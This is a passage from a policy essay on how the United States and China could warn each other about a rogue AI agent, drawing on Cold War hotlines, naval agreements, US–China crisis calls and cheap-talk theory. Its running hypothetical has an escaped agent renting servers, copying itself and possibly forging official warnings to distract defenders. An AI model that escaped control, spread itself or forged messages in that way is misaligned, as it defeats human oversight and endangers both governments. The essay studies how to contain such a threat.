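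The 1971 agreement is the closest Cold War precedent for a warning of rogue AI activity. Its word "unexplained" is especially useful because it requires a government to report an incident before it knows the cause, whereas the international health rules let a government finish its assessment first. The agreement still leaves room for evasion, because each government judges for itself whether an incident could lead to nuclear war.

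The US–China incident channel is currently more like the 1963 hotline than the 1971 agreement, because neither government has published a duty to report anything on it. An official reluctant to report an AI's escape can therefore point out that no rule requires it. The lack of a published duty would matter little if the channel were only for leaders to talk in a crisis.

It is hard to tell how well the 1971 duty worked. Most crisis messages are classified, and, as Ruhl points out, nobody can rerun history without hotlines for comparison. The duty's wording could also miss relevant cases. In November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a training exercise appeared on live American warning computers. The press reported the alarm, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter about the danger. Article 3 arguably did not apply, because it covers unidentified objects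 that warning systems detect, and there were none. An AI agreement could have the same weakness if it covered only agents that copied their own weights, because an agent can also pay a commercial provider to run a model for it.

### Rules for ships, and a meeting every year

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped each other, and aircraft flew low over the other side's ships or pretended to attack them. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber that had made several close passes of an American aircraft carrier crashed into the sea, killing its crew, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012). The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

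Most of the agreement concerns how crews should behave. Ships watching the other navy must keep a safe distance, and crews must not simulate attacks or shine lights at a passing ship's bridge. Ships near each other use agreed international signals, so a captain can announce a manoeuvre to the other crew without asking his government. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the navies must also give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. They exchange information about incidents through naval attachés, the officers who represent each navy at its embassy in the other's capital.

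Pedrozo cites another author's figure that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Naval Historical Foundation, 2016) also describes a substantial fall over the first decade. The agreement probably caused some of the fall, but relations between the two countries were improving in the early 1970s anyway. The October 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours is better evidence that the agreement worked. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, but the two navies had no serious incidents.

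The annual review meetings probably helped the agreement last. They dealt with practical business from the start, and the first one led to a 1973 protocol banning simulated attacks on merchant ships. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes a dispute in 1980, four months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around one American ship, the Harlan County, and two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and the American delegation went, although it declined the more lavish social events.

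The meetings led both navies to change their behavior. In 1983 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when his side raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual review, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman had an interest in praising an agreement his own service ran, but the navies kept meeting. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) reports a review in Washington in July 2019, five years after Russia annexed Crimea.

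### Routine notice of missile launches

By the mid-1980s, American and Soviet officials wanted a channel for messages that didn't need a president's attention. In September 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which began work in April 1988. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. They exchange text and images over satellite links.

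The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers mainly exchange the notices that other agreements require. According to the State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), they were not meant to manage crises or replace the hotline. The two governments may also use them to send other messages as a sign of goodwill, and can agree to add new kinds of notice. Staff from the two centres must meet at least once a year.

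The two countries soon gave the centres more to do. Earlier agreements required notice of only some missile tests, such as those aimed beyond the launching country's borders towards the other country. The State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of Launches* (1988) requires each country to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice includes the planned date, launch area and impact area, and is valid for four days.

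Launch notices reveal very little. For a launch from a submarine, a government can name an area as large as a quarter of an ocean, which is of little use to anyone hunting the submarine. It can also choose the size of the impact area. The other country's satellites and radars would probably detect the launch anyway, so the notice mainly explains a launch that would otherwise look alarming.

Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia still notify each other before missile launches, and that China has a similar agreement with Russia. But a government that announces a missile test a day ahead may still hide an accident, because a test displays its strength while an accident reveals a weakness.

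### The Norwegian rocket and the centre that never opened

Even a correct notice doesn't help if it doesn't reach the people who need it. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway's foreign ministry had sent a letter about the launches to Russia and other countries in the region. But according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident* (2022), the crew at a Russian radar station did not know what the rocket was, and it looked to them much like an American missile launched from a submarine. According to U.S. European Command's *This Week in EUCOM History*, Russia put its nuclear forces on alert, and aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike.

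The Atomic Heritage Foundation thinks a bureaucratic error probably kept the letter from Russian officials. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2005), a website that published the letter, suggests instead that because scientists had launched more than 600 rockets from the same site, officials may have registered the letter without noticing that this rocket would be much bigger. If so, years of routine notices had made the unusual one easier to miss.

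A former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age, but Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) questions whether it was. Either way, the notice did not reach the Russian radar crew. An AI warning could fail the same way if Chinese diplomats received a list of sixty servers on Monday and filed it with the week's ordinary cybersecurity bulletins, so that the night staff at the hosting company in Guizhou never saw it.

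One remedy was to have officers from both countries work together. American and Russian officers did this in Colorado for a few weeks around New Year 2000, in case the date change caused false alarms in warning computers. In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would share data on missile launches, but it never opened. The governments disagreed over taxes and over who would be liable for accidents during construction, and relations worsened before they settled these questions.

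The temporary centre had a deadline that neither government could move. The governments could keep postponing the permanent centre because it had no such deadline, and the US–China incident channel doesn't have one either.

### How a rogue AI differs from a missile or a ship

Ruhl recommends adapting the 1963 and 1971 agreements to AI through an AI hotline and an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement", which could also require notice of large training runs and new military AI systems. In one of his examples, China learns that an advanced AI from a third country has started accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and it has only minutes to coordinate with the United States.

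The comparison works well for this example because neither country has to admit to an escape. It works less well for a rogue AI that belongs to an American or Chinese company. Governments owned the missiles and warships that the Cold War agreements covered, so an admiral who promised that his captains would keep their distance could order them to do it. The American government doesn't command OpenAI's engineers in that way.

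Pedrozo raises a similar objection to an incidents-at-sea agreement with China. He argues that most of the harassment of American ships came from Chinese civilian agencies and private boats, which a navy-to-navy agreement wouldn't cover. In March 2009, for example, two cargo ships stopped in front of an American surveillance ship and forced it to make an emergency halt. The 1973 protocol protected merchant ships from simulated attacks but gave their crews no duties. An AI agreement between governments would have the same gap unless each country's own laws required companies to report.

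Missiles are also easier to count than copies of an AI agent. A launch notice describes one missile, one launch area and one four-day period. The agent in Ohio and Guizhou could start fifty more copies while an official was drafting the notice. Washington might truthfully report at noon that the agent was running on sixty servers and be wrong by evening, and Beijing could mistake the error for deception.

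Satellites can detect a missile launch and radar can show where the missile is going, but an AI agent renting servers looks much like any other customer. Training runs are also harder to detect than launches, so the notices of them that Ruhl proposes would be riskier to send, because they could reveal a project the rival had not detected. An AI warning may be easier to check in one way, because Chinese officials can inspect the servers at the hosting company in Guizhou, whereas Soviet officers could not inspect an American submarine to confirm what Washington told them.

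The recipient of an AI warning would also have to do more. When Johnson explained the flight towards the Liberty, he mainly needed Soviet commanders to do nothing. Article 2 of the 1971 agreement likewise leaves the country that owns a nuclear weapon to make it safe. But if an American AI agent is running in Guizhou, only China can lawfully shut down the servers. Washington therefore has to persuade Beijing to act, which is harder than persuading it not to retaliate.

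Finally, nuclear war would have devastated both countries. In the model of the decision to warn, this means spillover was very high and a rival had almost nothing to gain by letting an accident continue. Neither is necessarily true of the agent in the Chinese shipyard. The Cold War agreements are therefore better evidence about an AI that could cause a catastrophe in both countries, or lead one to think the other was attacking, than about one that is quietly stealing from a single company.

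### What could still work for AI

The 1971 duty to report unexplained incidents would be worth copying, with two changes. First, the threshold would have to be lower than a risk of nuclear war, because almost no AI incident would meet that threshold before it was too late. An agent of unknown origin acquiring servers in both countries could be enough to require a report. Second, the country where the servers are would have to stop the system, and the developer's country would have to help. Under these rules, if Washington found such an agent on servers in Ohio and Guizhou, it would have to tell Beijing that night, before it knew who had built the agent.

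The example of the risk reduction centres suggests sending these reports through a separate channel from the leaders' line. Trained staff could pass on wallet addresses and file signatures every week without a president approving each message. If the agent's activity began to look like a military attack, the leaders could talk already knowing the technical facts. The Norwegian case suggests the staff would also need a clear way to mark the rare message that isn't routine.

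The naval reviews worked partly because the people who attended understood ships and could change how their crews behaved. An AI equivalent would need diplomats, engineers who understand the agents, and cloud companies that can close the agents' accounts. Companies might not speak freely in front of a rival government, but each country could question its own companies first and send technical officials to the joint meeting.

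The two governments could test the whole arrangement before an emergency. Washington could send Beijing an invented wallet address, clearly marked as a drill, late on a Sunday night. Both could then time how long it took for a hosting company in Guizhou to search its records and for the answer to reach Washington. Beijing could do the same with a company in Ohio. A drill would reveal no secrets about either country's AI, and it would catch the kind of failure that kept Norway's letter from reaching the Russian radar crew.

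## Have the United States and China used their existing crisis lines?

The United States and China have used their crisis lines mostly for routine calls and for conversations officials had arranged days in advance. In several emergencies since 1999, Chinese officials have answered American calls late or refused to take them. Contact has worked better when one military wanted to reassure the other or gave notice before anything had gone wrong.

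### The lines and what they were for

| Arrangement | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential hotline (1998) | A direct line between the two leaders | Any duty to call or answer |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (1998) | Yearly meetings about safety at sea and in the air | A way to talk during an emergency |
| Defence telephone link (2008) | Calls between the two defence ministries | Any guarantee that someone will pick up |
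| Two memoranda on military activities and encounters (2014) | Notice of major military activities, and rules for ships and aircraft that meet | Agreement on where American forces may operate |
| Cybercrime hotline (promised in 2015) | A way to escalate requests for help that have run into trouble | Any duty to volunteer a warning |

The *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998) provides for the two defence ministries to meet for two or three days each year, led by an admiral or general, and allows working groups and special meetings if both sides agree. Unlike the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, it gives captains no rules to follow. In *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a report for Congress, Kan (2014) calls the arrangement "talk about talking". The two militaries did not hold their first joint exercise under it, a search and rescue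 drill, until 2006.

American officials began discussing a defence telephone link with China in 2003. The Pentagon announced a formal agreement on 29 February 2008, according to Patterson in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008) describes the first call, made that April, in which the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, congratulated his Chinese counterpart on a promotion. Kan records that three years later the top American military officer, Admiral Mike Mullen, still said he wished he could "pick up the phone" in a crisis.

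The 2014 memoranda drew on international rules for avoiding collisions. In 2015 the two ministries added rules for aircraft and a procedure for notifying each other of military crises over the telephone link.

The cybercrime hotline is the most similar of the five lines to the AI incident channel. Presidents Obama and Xi announced it in September 2015 and agreed that each government would respond to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. By October 2017, the two governments had described the line as established and promised to use it for urgent cases. The talks that included the hotline seem to have lapsed after that, and there is little public evidence that either government used it in a serious incident.

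### Belgrade and Hainan

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said it had meant to hit a different building, which many people in China didn't believe. President Clinton had earlier said that the presidential hotline would make it easier to confer "at a moment's notice". After the bombing, he tried to phone Jiang Zemin, the Chinese leader. According to the military affairs site War on the Rocks, Jiang refused the call for several days and suspended contacts between the two militaries.

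Neither president used the hotline after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea on 1 April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days. John Keefe, an American embassy official, remembered it as "the day of phone calls not returned". War on the Rocks reports that the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador, but Pacific Forum (2022) reports that China answered no calls for 24 hours.

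Kan recounts that Washington also restricted contact after the collision. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, ruled out visits to China by American ships and military aircraft and approved other contacts case by case. The United States had suspended military contacts altogether in 1989, after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing. Both governments have therefore treated contact as a favour they can withdraw, though China has withdrawn it more often during emergencies.

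In December 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The ship's crew acknowledged the Americans' radio messages asking for the drone back, then ignored them. China returned the drone five days later, and apparently neither side used the defence telephone link during that time.

### Taiwan and the balloon

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China responded by cancelling a call between regional commanders, a round of defence policy talks and the yearly maritime meeting. China kept the telephone link, but its defence officials reportedly didn't take calls from their American counterparts that week.

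Six months later, a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers. China refused, and its defence ministry said five days later that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

The balloon is the closest of these cases to a rogue AI. Beijing said it was a civilian research airship that the wind had blown far off course. American officials said it was for spying, though some later thought the wind might have carried it off its intended course. If so, China knew for days that it had lost control of a device heading into its rival's territory. The balloon entered American airspace near Alaska on 28 January, but China didn't explain it publicly until 3 February, a day after the Pentagon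 had told the public. An early message would have embarrassed China, but it might have prevented much of the suspicion that followed.

The same month, the United States told Russia a few hours beforehand that President Biden would visit Kyiv, so that Russian forces wouldn't endanger him by mistake. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* treats this as evidence that the old Cold War channels still worked. Washington was arming Ukraine against Russia at the time, so hostility alone can't explain why Beijing refused a call that February.

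### Calls that got through

In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, phoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October and told him that the United States had no plan to attack. On 31 December, Li's side asked for another call. They spoke on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, and Milley assured Li that the American government was stable.

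These calls are good evidence that the two militaries can correct a dangerous mistake by phone. They are weaker evidence about emergencies, because staff had time to arrange the calls and Milley was not admitting an accident or asking China to do anything.

Milley's calls to Li also show that a caller can face consequences at home. The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa revealed the calls in 2021 and reported that Milley had promised to warn Li if an attack was coming. Milley told the Senate that the defence secretary's office had known about both calls and that other officials had listened in. Donald Trump, who was president when Milley made them, wrote in 2023 that such an act would once have carried the death penalty. In 2025, with Trump back in office, the Pentagon withdrew Milley's bodyguards and security clearance. An American officer who wanted to warn Beijing about a rogue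 AI would probably insist on a clear order from the president first, which would take time.

The suspension that followed Pelosi's visit lasted until Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to restore military contacts. The countries' top officers spoke by video that December. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*, the Chinese defence ministry called the results "positive and constructive" and asked Washington for "concrete actions" in return. In September 2024 the American commander for the Pacific held a video call with the head of China's Southern Theater Command, whose area includes the South China Sea. China also notified the United States that month before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. No agreement between the two countries required the notice, and the Pentagon welcomed it.

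The American military reported fewer dangerous Chinese manoeuvres around its aircraft after the San Francisco summit. The renewed contacts may have helped, but Chinese leaders, who had agreed to talk in order to improve relations, could also have told their pilots to be careful for the same reason.

The improvement was fragile. In November 2024 China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that this was the first breakdown in a year. By May 2025 the Washington think tank CSIS said that the two countries had no crisis management channels, according to *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025). This was not strictly true, because the telephone link still existed, but officials could not rely on it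 much.

### Why the calls fail

American officials usually blame Beijing for not answering. Kurt Campbell, deputy secretary of state under Biden, wrote in October 2025 that China "has resisted establishing and codifying even basic rules of the road", as quoted by The Watch, an American military magazine. Kan describes a longer pattern in which China suspended military exchanges after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010. Americans who hold this view think Beijing uses contact as leverage and expects American concessions in return.

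Chinese officials and analysts object that the lines address the wrong problem. American ships and aircraft regularly patrol close to China, and Beijing wants them to stop. If a phone call can keep a collision from becoming a war, an American commander has less reason to stay away. Some Chinese analysts compare crisis lines to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to speed. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, the Chinese defence minister, Li Shangfu, said that the way to prevent accidents was for other countries to keep their warships and aircraft away.

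Economists would call this moral hazard, which means that people take more risks when they are protected from the consequences. The argument is reasonable up to a point. If Beijing wants the patrols to feel dangerous, a reliable phone line works against that aim. Kan reports a similar assessment, that the confrontations come from conflicting interests, not misunderstanding. At a maritime meeting in 2010, Chinese officers told the Americans that any future collision would be entirely the United States' fault.

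But China's own conduct weakens the objection to patrols. In 2012 its navy operated off Hawaii and Guam, at a distance from shore at which China objects to American military activity off its own coast. A more serious problem is that an accident, however it began, can kill Chinese pilots and start a war that Beijing doesn't want. Some Chinese officials and experts accept this. General Liang Guanglie, then defence minister, acknowledged in 2010 that an accidental shot could raise military tension. In Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a Chinese military expert says that emergency mechanisms could keep unexpected incidents from escalating.

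The Chinese chain of command is another reason for silence. China's armed forces belong to the Communist Party and take orders from its Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The defence minister, who would take a call from the Pentagon, does not command troops. An officer who answered before the leadership had settled its position might say something the leadership later had to contradict, and could ruin his career. Before the telephone link existed, the Hudson Institute's *A military hotline would mean little* argued that such a link would do little to overcome these differences in how the two defence establishments respond to emergencies.

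Slow decision-making fits the 2001 collision well, because China did eventually answer. It doesn't explain 2023, when Beijing refused the call and gave a political reason. Li Zuocheng's side requested the January 2021 call, which suggests that China can arrange a conversation when its leaders want information. Both explanations seem right at different stages of a crisis. In the first hours, nobody may have permission to answer, and later the leadership may decide that silence is useful.

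### The memorandum of 2026

In November 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the United States and China had agreed to set up military channels. After the Washington summit in September 2026, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

Officers from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. The American account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), mentions "additional channels" and faster ways to communicate. Neither that account nor the Chinese defence ministry's, in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), mentions a signing. On 15 November the Russian magazine Profile summarised a South China Morning Post report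 that negotiators hoped to reach an agreement before the Shenzhen summit, but that divisions within the American administration were slowing them down. If that is right, Washington was partly responsible for the delay.

The two militaries held their yearly maritime meeting in Shanghai during the week of the summit. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that they reviewed the 2014 rules for encounters and discussed topics for 2027. The article does not mention the new memorandum either. By late November there was no public evidence that anyone had signed the memorandum.

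Neither government has published a draft of the memorandum. The 2015 procedure already covers crisis notices over the telephone link, so the memorandum will add little unless it gets someone to answer. A promise to acknowledge a message within an hour, for example, would let a duty officer reply before the leadership decides what to say about the incident.

### Would a warning about a shared danger meet the same objection?

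Beijing could make a version of the seat belt argument about AI. If Chinese defenders will quickly remove any copies of an escaped American agent that reach Guizhou, American companies and their government have a little less reason to be careful about running powerful agents that might escape. George Chen, the consultant who spoke to Lim and Kok, said China sees America's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem in the AI competition. A Chinese official who agreed might ask why China should help clean up after American companies that are racing to stay ahead of it.

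The argument is weaker for AI than for patrols, though. American forces operate near China much more often than Chinese forces operate near the United States, so a military line mainly protects an activity that Beijing wants to end. But both countries build powerful AI, and either might need the other's help if an AI escaped. Lim and Kok also report that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it catching up in AI, so it is not asking everyone to stop building it.

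China would also have more to lose by refusing to listen. The balloon was already in the sea when Beijing declined the call about it, but if Beijing ignored a message about sixty servers in Guizhou, the AI agent on them would keep running in China. A danger that might discourage an American captain from sailing too close would not deter an AI agent.

The chain of command would be at least as big a problem. If a warning left Washington after 18 hours, as on the fast timetable, and Beijing took as long to answer as it did in 2001, its reply would come 30 to 42 hours after the first sign of trouble. A warning can be useful without a reply, but only if someone in China has the authority to act on it.

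Beijing has also cut off cooperation on shared dangers to make a political point. When it cancelled the military meetings in August 2022, it also suspended climate talks and cooperation against illegal drugs. It could do the same to the AI dialogue after an American arms sale to Taiwan or more chip controls. IAPS proposes modelling an AI dialogue on the 1998 maritime agreement, and argues that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The maritime meetings have lasted 28 years, but with gaps when relations were worst.

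Satellites offer a more hopeful example. For years, NASA wrote to China when an American satellite might hit a Chinese one, offering to move its own. In October 2025 a NASA official, Alvin Drew, said that China's space agency had for the first time sent such a message, advising NASA to leave its satellite on course while China moved its own. Neither side had to admit a mistake, and engineers could check the orbits for themselves. The country sending the message also moved its own satellite, whereas if the United States warned China about an AI agent in Guizhou, it would be asking China to deal with the agent.

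## What warning could a state afford to send, and would it be believed?

A state could usually risk sending a short list of technical traces left by a rogue AI, and its rival would probably act on the list if the rival could check the traces itself. A warning that asked the rival to shut down its data centres would need much stronger evidence, because the sender might benefit from the shutdown even if there were no rogue AI.

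### When should a rival believe a message it can't check?

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that require no sacrifice to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when people should believe such messages. In their example, a company must give Sally either a demanding job or an undemanding one, and only Sally knows her ability. If she prefers the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, so the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, the company learns nothing when she says she is able. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false.

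A warning about a rogue AI can resemble either case, depending on what the sender asks for. Suppose Washington tells Beijing, without evidence, that an agent of unknown origin is renting servers in Guizhou. The table shows how Washington would fare if Beijing did as asked, in the arbitrary units of the earlier model.

| Washington's request | If the agent is real | If there is no agent |
|---|---|---|
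| Search for one wallet and close sixty servers | Gains 20 | Loses 2 |
| Shut down China's AI data centres for a week | Gains 25 | Gains 10 |

Asking China to search for a wallet because of a false warning would only waste Chinese officials' time and make Washington look careless. But Washington might want China to comply with a request to shut down data centres whether or not the agent existed, because the shutdown would slow Chinese AI development.

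Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of an undetected rogue AI agent in Guizhou, and that Washington would report a real one 80 per cent of the time. If Washington would mistakenly send a warning in 5 per cent of cases where there is no agent, its warning should raise Beijing's estimate to (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 64 per cent. If Washington would send a false warning in 40 per cent of those cases because it gains from lying, the estimate should rise only to 18 per cent.

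Even an 18 per cent chance that the warning is true could justify a search. If searching would do Beijing 1 unit of harm, and would prevent 20 units if the warning is true, it is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 5 per cent. Shutting down the data centres might do 50 units of harm and prevent 100, so Beijing would need to be more than 50 per cent sure.

Washington could also send a false warning to learn how China responds, for example by watching which machines Chinese defenders protect first. Beijing could limit what Washington learns by searching quietly and replying only that the message had arrived.

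Suspicion of this kind already exists on both sides. Before the September 2026 talks, a post from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV called for distinguishing a "genuine security threat" from competition over technology, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). According to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. An American official could easily wonder whether the report was issued for security reasons or to help Chinese companies.

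In theory, a listener can always ignore everything a speaker says, which leaves the speaker no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin call this babbling and think it absurd between people who share a language and some interests. It is less absurd between the United States and China, because Chinese officials have left American calls unanswered in several crises. But MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) notes that messages can be informative when the two sides' preferences partly align, which happens more often than people might expect. An agent that could spread to both countries gives Washington and Beijing at least partly aligned preferences.

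### Why a rough severity scale could work better than a precise one

Washington might be honest about the agent's existence but exaggerate the danger to make Beijing act faster. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models such a speaker and shows that the listener can learn only roughly what the speaker knows.

Suppose an incident's severity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Beijing wants its response to match the severity, but Washington always wants a response 10 points stronger. If Washington could report any number, it would add 10 to the true severity. Beijing would then subtract 10, Washington would add 20, and Beijing would soon learn nothing from the numbers.

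Now suppose the only possible messages are "low", for 0 to 30, and "high", for 30 to 100. Beijing responds to the average of each range, 15 or 65. If the true severity is 20, Washington wants a response of 30. Saying "low" gets a response 15 points too weak, but saying "high" gets one 35 points too strong, so Washington tells the truth. At a severity of exactly 30, it wants a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so the boundary has to be at 30.

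| How much stronger a response the sender wants | Most levels that an honest scale can have |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, so the message carries no information |

The same arithmetic applies to a government that wants to play down its own AI's escape. Nobody could measure either government's bias this exactly, but the result is a good reason to prefer two or three warning levels to a score out of 100.

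### What makes a warning more believable

The simplest remedy for doubt is evidence that the recipient can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* points out that most research assumes either that speakers can withhold information but not lie, or that they can lie freely, and it treats these as the two ends of a range. A real warning would probably contain some claims that the recipient could check and some that it couldn't. If the United States warned China about a rogue agent, Chinese officials could check whether a certain wallet had paid a hosting company in Guizhou, but not a prediction that the agent would attack banks next. Finding the agent wouldn't prove that the Americans hadn't put it there, but Chinese engineers would want to remove it anyway.

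Washington could also make its warning more credible by shutting down American machines, which a liar would be unwilling to do. Before asking Beijing to shut down sixty servers, it could shut down the forty in Ohio and share records of what was on them. If it needed Chinese data centres to close for a week, it could close comparable American ones for the same week. This would answer the demand in the CCTV post that the United States first prove its rules work equally well against its own companies.

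An embarrassing admission is believable for a similar reason. Farrell and Rabin suggest that a listener ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" If Washington said that an American laboratory had lost control of its AI, Beijing would struggle to think of a motive for inventing the story.

A record of accurate messages would also help. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) shows how someone with uncertain motives can become credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, and when they would gain by exploiting that reputation. Washington could send ten true warnings about minor incidents and then, during a crisis over Taiwan, a false one that persuaded China to disconnect a military network. Beijing should therefore rely on the record when Washington asks for a search, but demand fresh evidence when Washington asks for something that would weaken China's defences. Political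 hostility can also outweigh a good record. Putin had been grateful for earlier American tips, but that hostility led him to dismiss the public warnings before the Crocus City Hall attack.

### Forged warnings

Beijing would also have to decide whether a warning had really come from Washington. On 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attacks on Mumbai, someone claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned Pakistan's president and threatened military action. Pakistan kept its air force on "highest alert" for the next 24 hours, Reuters reported. A Pakistani minister said the call had come from a verified number at the Indian foreign ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). In *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), Mukherjee denied making the call and said he had heard about it from friends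 in third countries. The caller reportedly also tried to reach the American secretary of state but did not get past her officials' checks.

A rogue AI might be able to imitate an official's voice or write from a stolen account. It could send Beijing a list of servers it wasn't using to keep defenders busy, or so many false alarms that staff stopped reading them. Its most useful forgery might be a message sent a few hours after a real warning, saying the danger was over.

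Digital signatures would help authenticate a warning, but an agent that had stolen a government's secret key could sign any message. The two governments could exchange keys in person, store them on devices with no network connection, and confirm serious messages by calling back on a number agreed beforehand. They should apply the same checks to a message that cancels a warning.

These checks take time, but Chinese officials could act before finishing them. The hosting company in Guizhou could search its records for a wallet address while officials were still working out who had sent the warning. If the company found sixty servers running the agent, the sender's identity would matter much less. It should still inspect the servers before switching them off, in case the warning was forged and listed a hospital's machines.

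### How much to reveal

The detecting state could limit what a warning costs by choosing what to include.

| Content | What the sender gives away | What the rival can check | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | That it has seen certain wallets, addresses or files | Nearly all of it | Finding and closing servers |
| A severity level | How dangerous it thinks the AI is | Almost nothing | Getting a senior official's attention |
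| Full details | The AI's origin and abilities, the security failure and perhaps an intelligence source | Some of it, with the developer's help | Predicting what the AI will do next |

A warning that combined indicators with a severity level would work well, because defenders would know what to search for and how urgently. The state could share full details later if the agent kept spreading.

The governments could base their scale on existing definitions. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) distinguishes AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which might cause it, and proposes grading both by severity. The agent in Guizhou would mostly count as a hazard while it was only renting servers. If the scale covered only incidents, the governments would therefore miss the best time to send a warning.

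Here is a minimal message, with W and F standing for the actual wallet address and file signature:

> Monday, 22:00 UTC. Level 2 of 3: an AI agent is acquiring servers without authorisation and may be spreading. It has paid for servers in Guizhou from wallet W. It uses a program with file signature F. We saw it active today. Please search for W and F, keep copies of what you find, and confirm receipt within one hour. We will send an update by 22:00 UTC on Tuesday.

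The message reveals that American officials know about the wallet. Revealing this wouldn't expose a spy if they found the address on the servers in Ohio and the payments appear in a public cryptocurrency ledger. But Chinese analysts could search the same ledger for the agent's other payments and might discover that it had also been in Ohio. The word "today" hides the exact time of the sighting, though if the company's records showed that the agent had arrived three weeks earlier, Beijing might ask how long Washington had known.

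The message doesn't mention the model, its developer, the name on the account or how the Americans found the agent. It also doesn't claim that Washington lacks this information, so it would remain true if the agent turned out to be American. But if Washington knew about the wallet only because it was spying on the hosting company, even this message could expose the operation.

### Who would send and receive it?

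Ruhl proposed a hotline in June 2024, more than two years before the two governments agreed to open an incident channel. He thought they could either build a separate AI line or agree to discuss AI on their existing ones. He wanted the hotline to cover military systems too. In one of his examples, an American autonomous weapon malfunctions in the South China Sea, and Washington wants to tell the Chinese military that the weapon's actions are unintended.

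*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of IAPS, argues for a separate line, partly because the existing defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. On the 18-hour timetable, officials who booked a call once the warning was ready would speak 66 hours after the first sign of trouble. The paper proposes that civilian agencies run a voluntary line for technical facts, with no discussion of attribution and no exchange of intelligence. This would suit the minimal message, except that the paper defines an incident as something that needs "an urgent large-scale response". Sixty rented servers might not qualify, though officials could still mention them in the routine exchanges it also proposes.

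Sarah Godek and Elmgren propose a broader AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, also for IAPS. It would have four functions:

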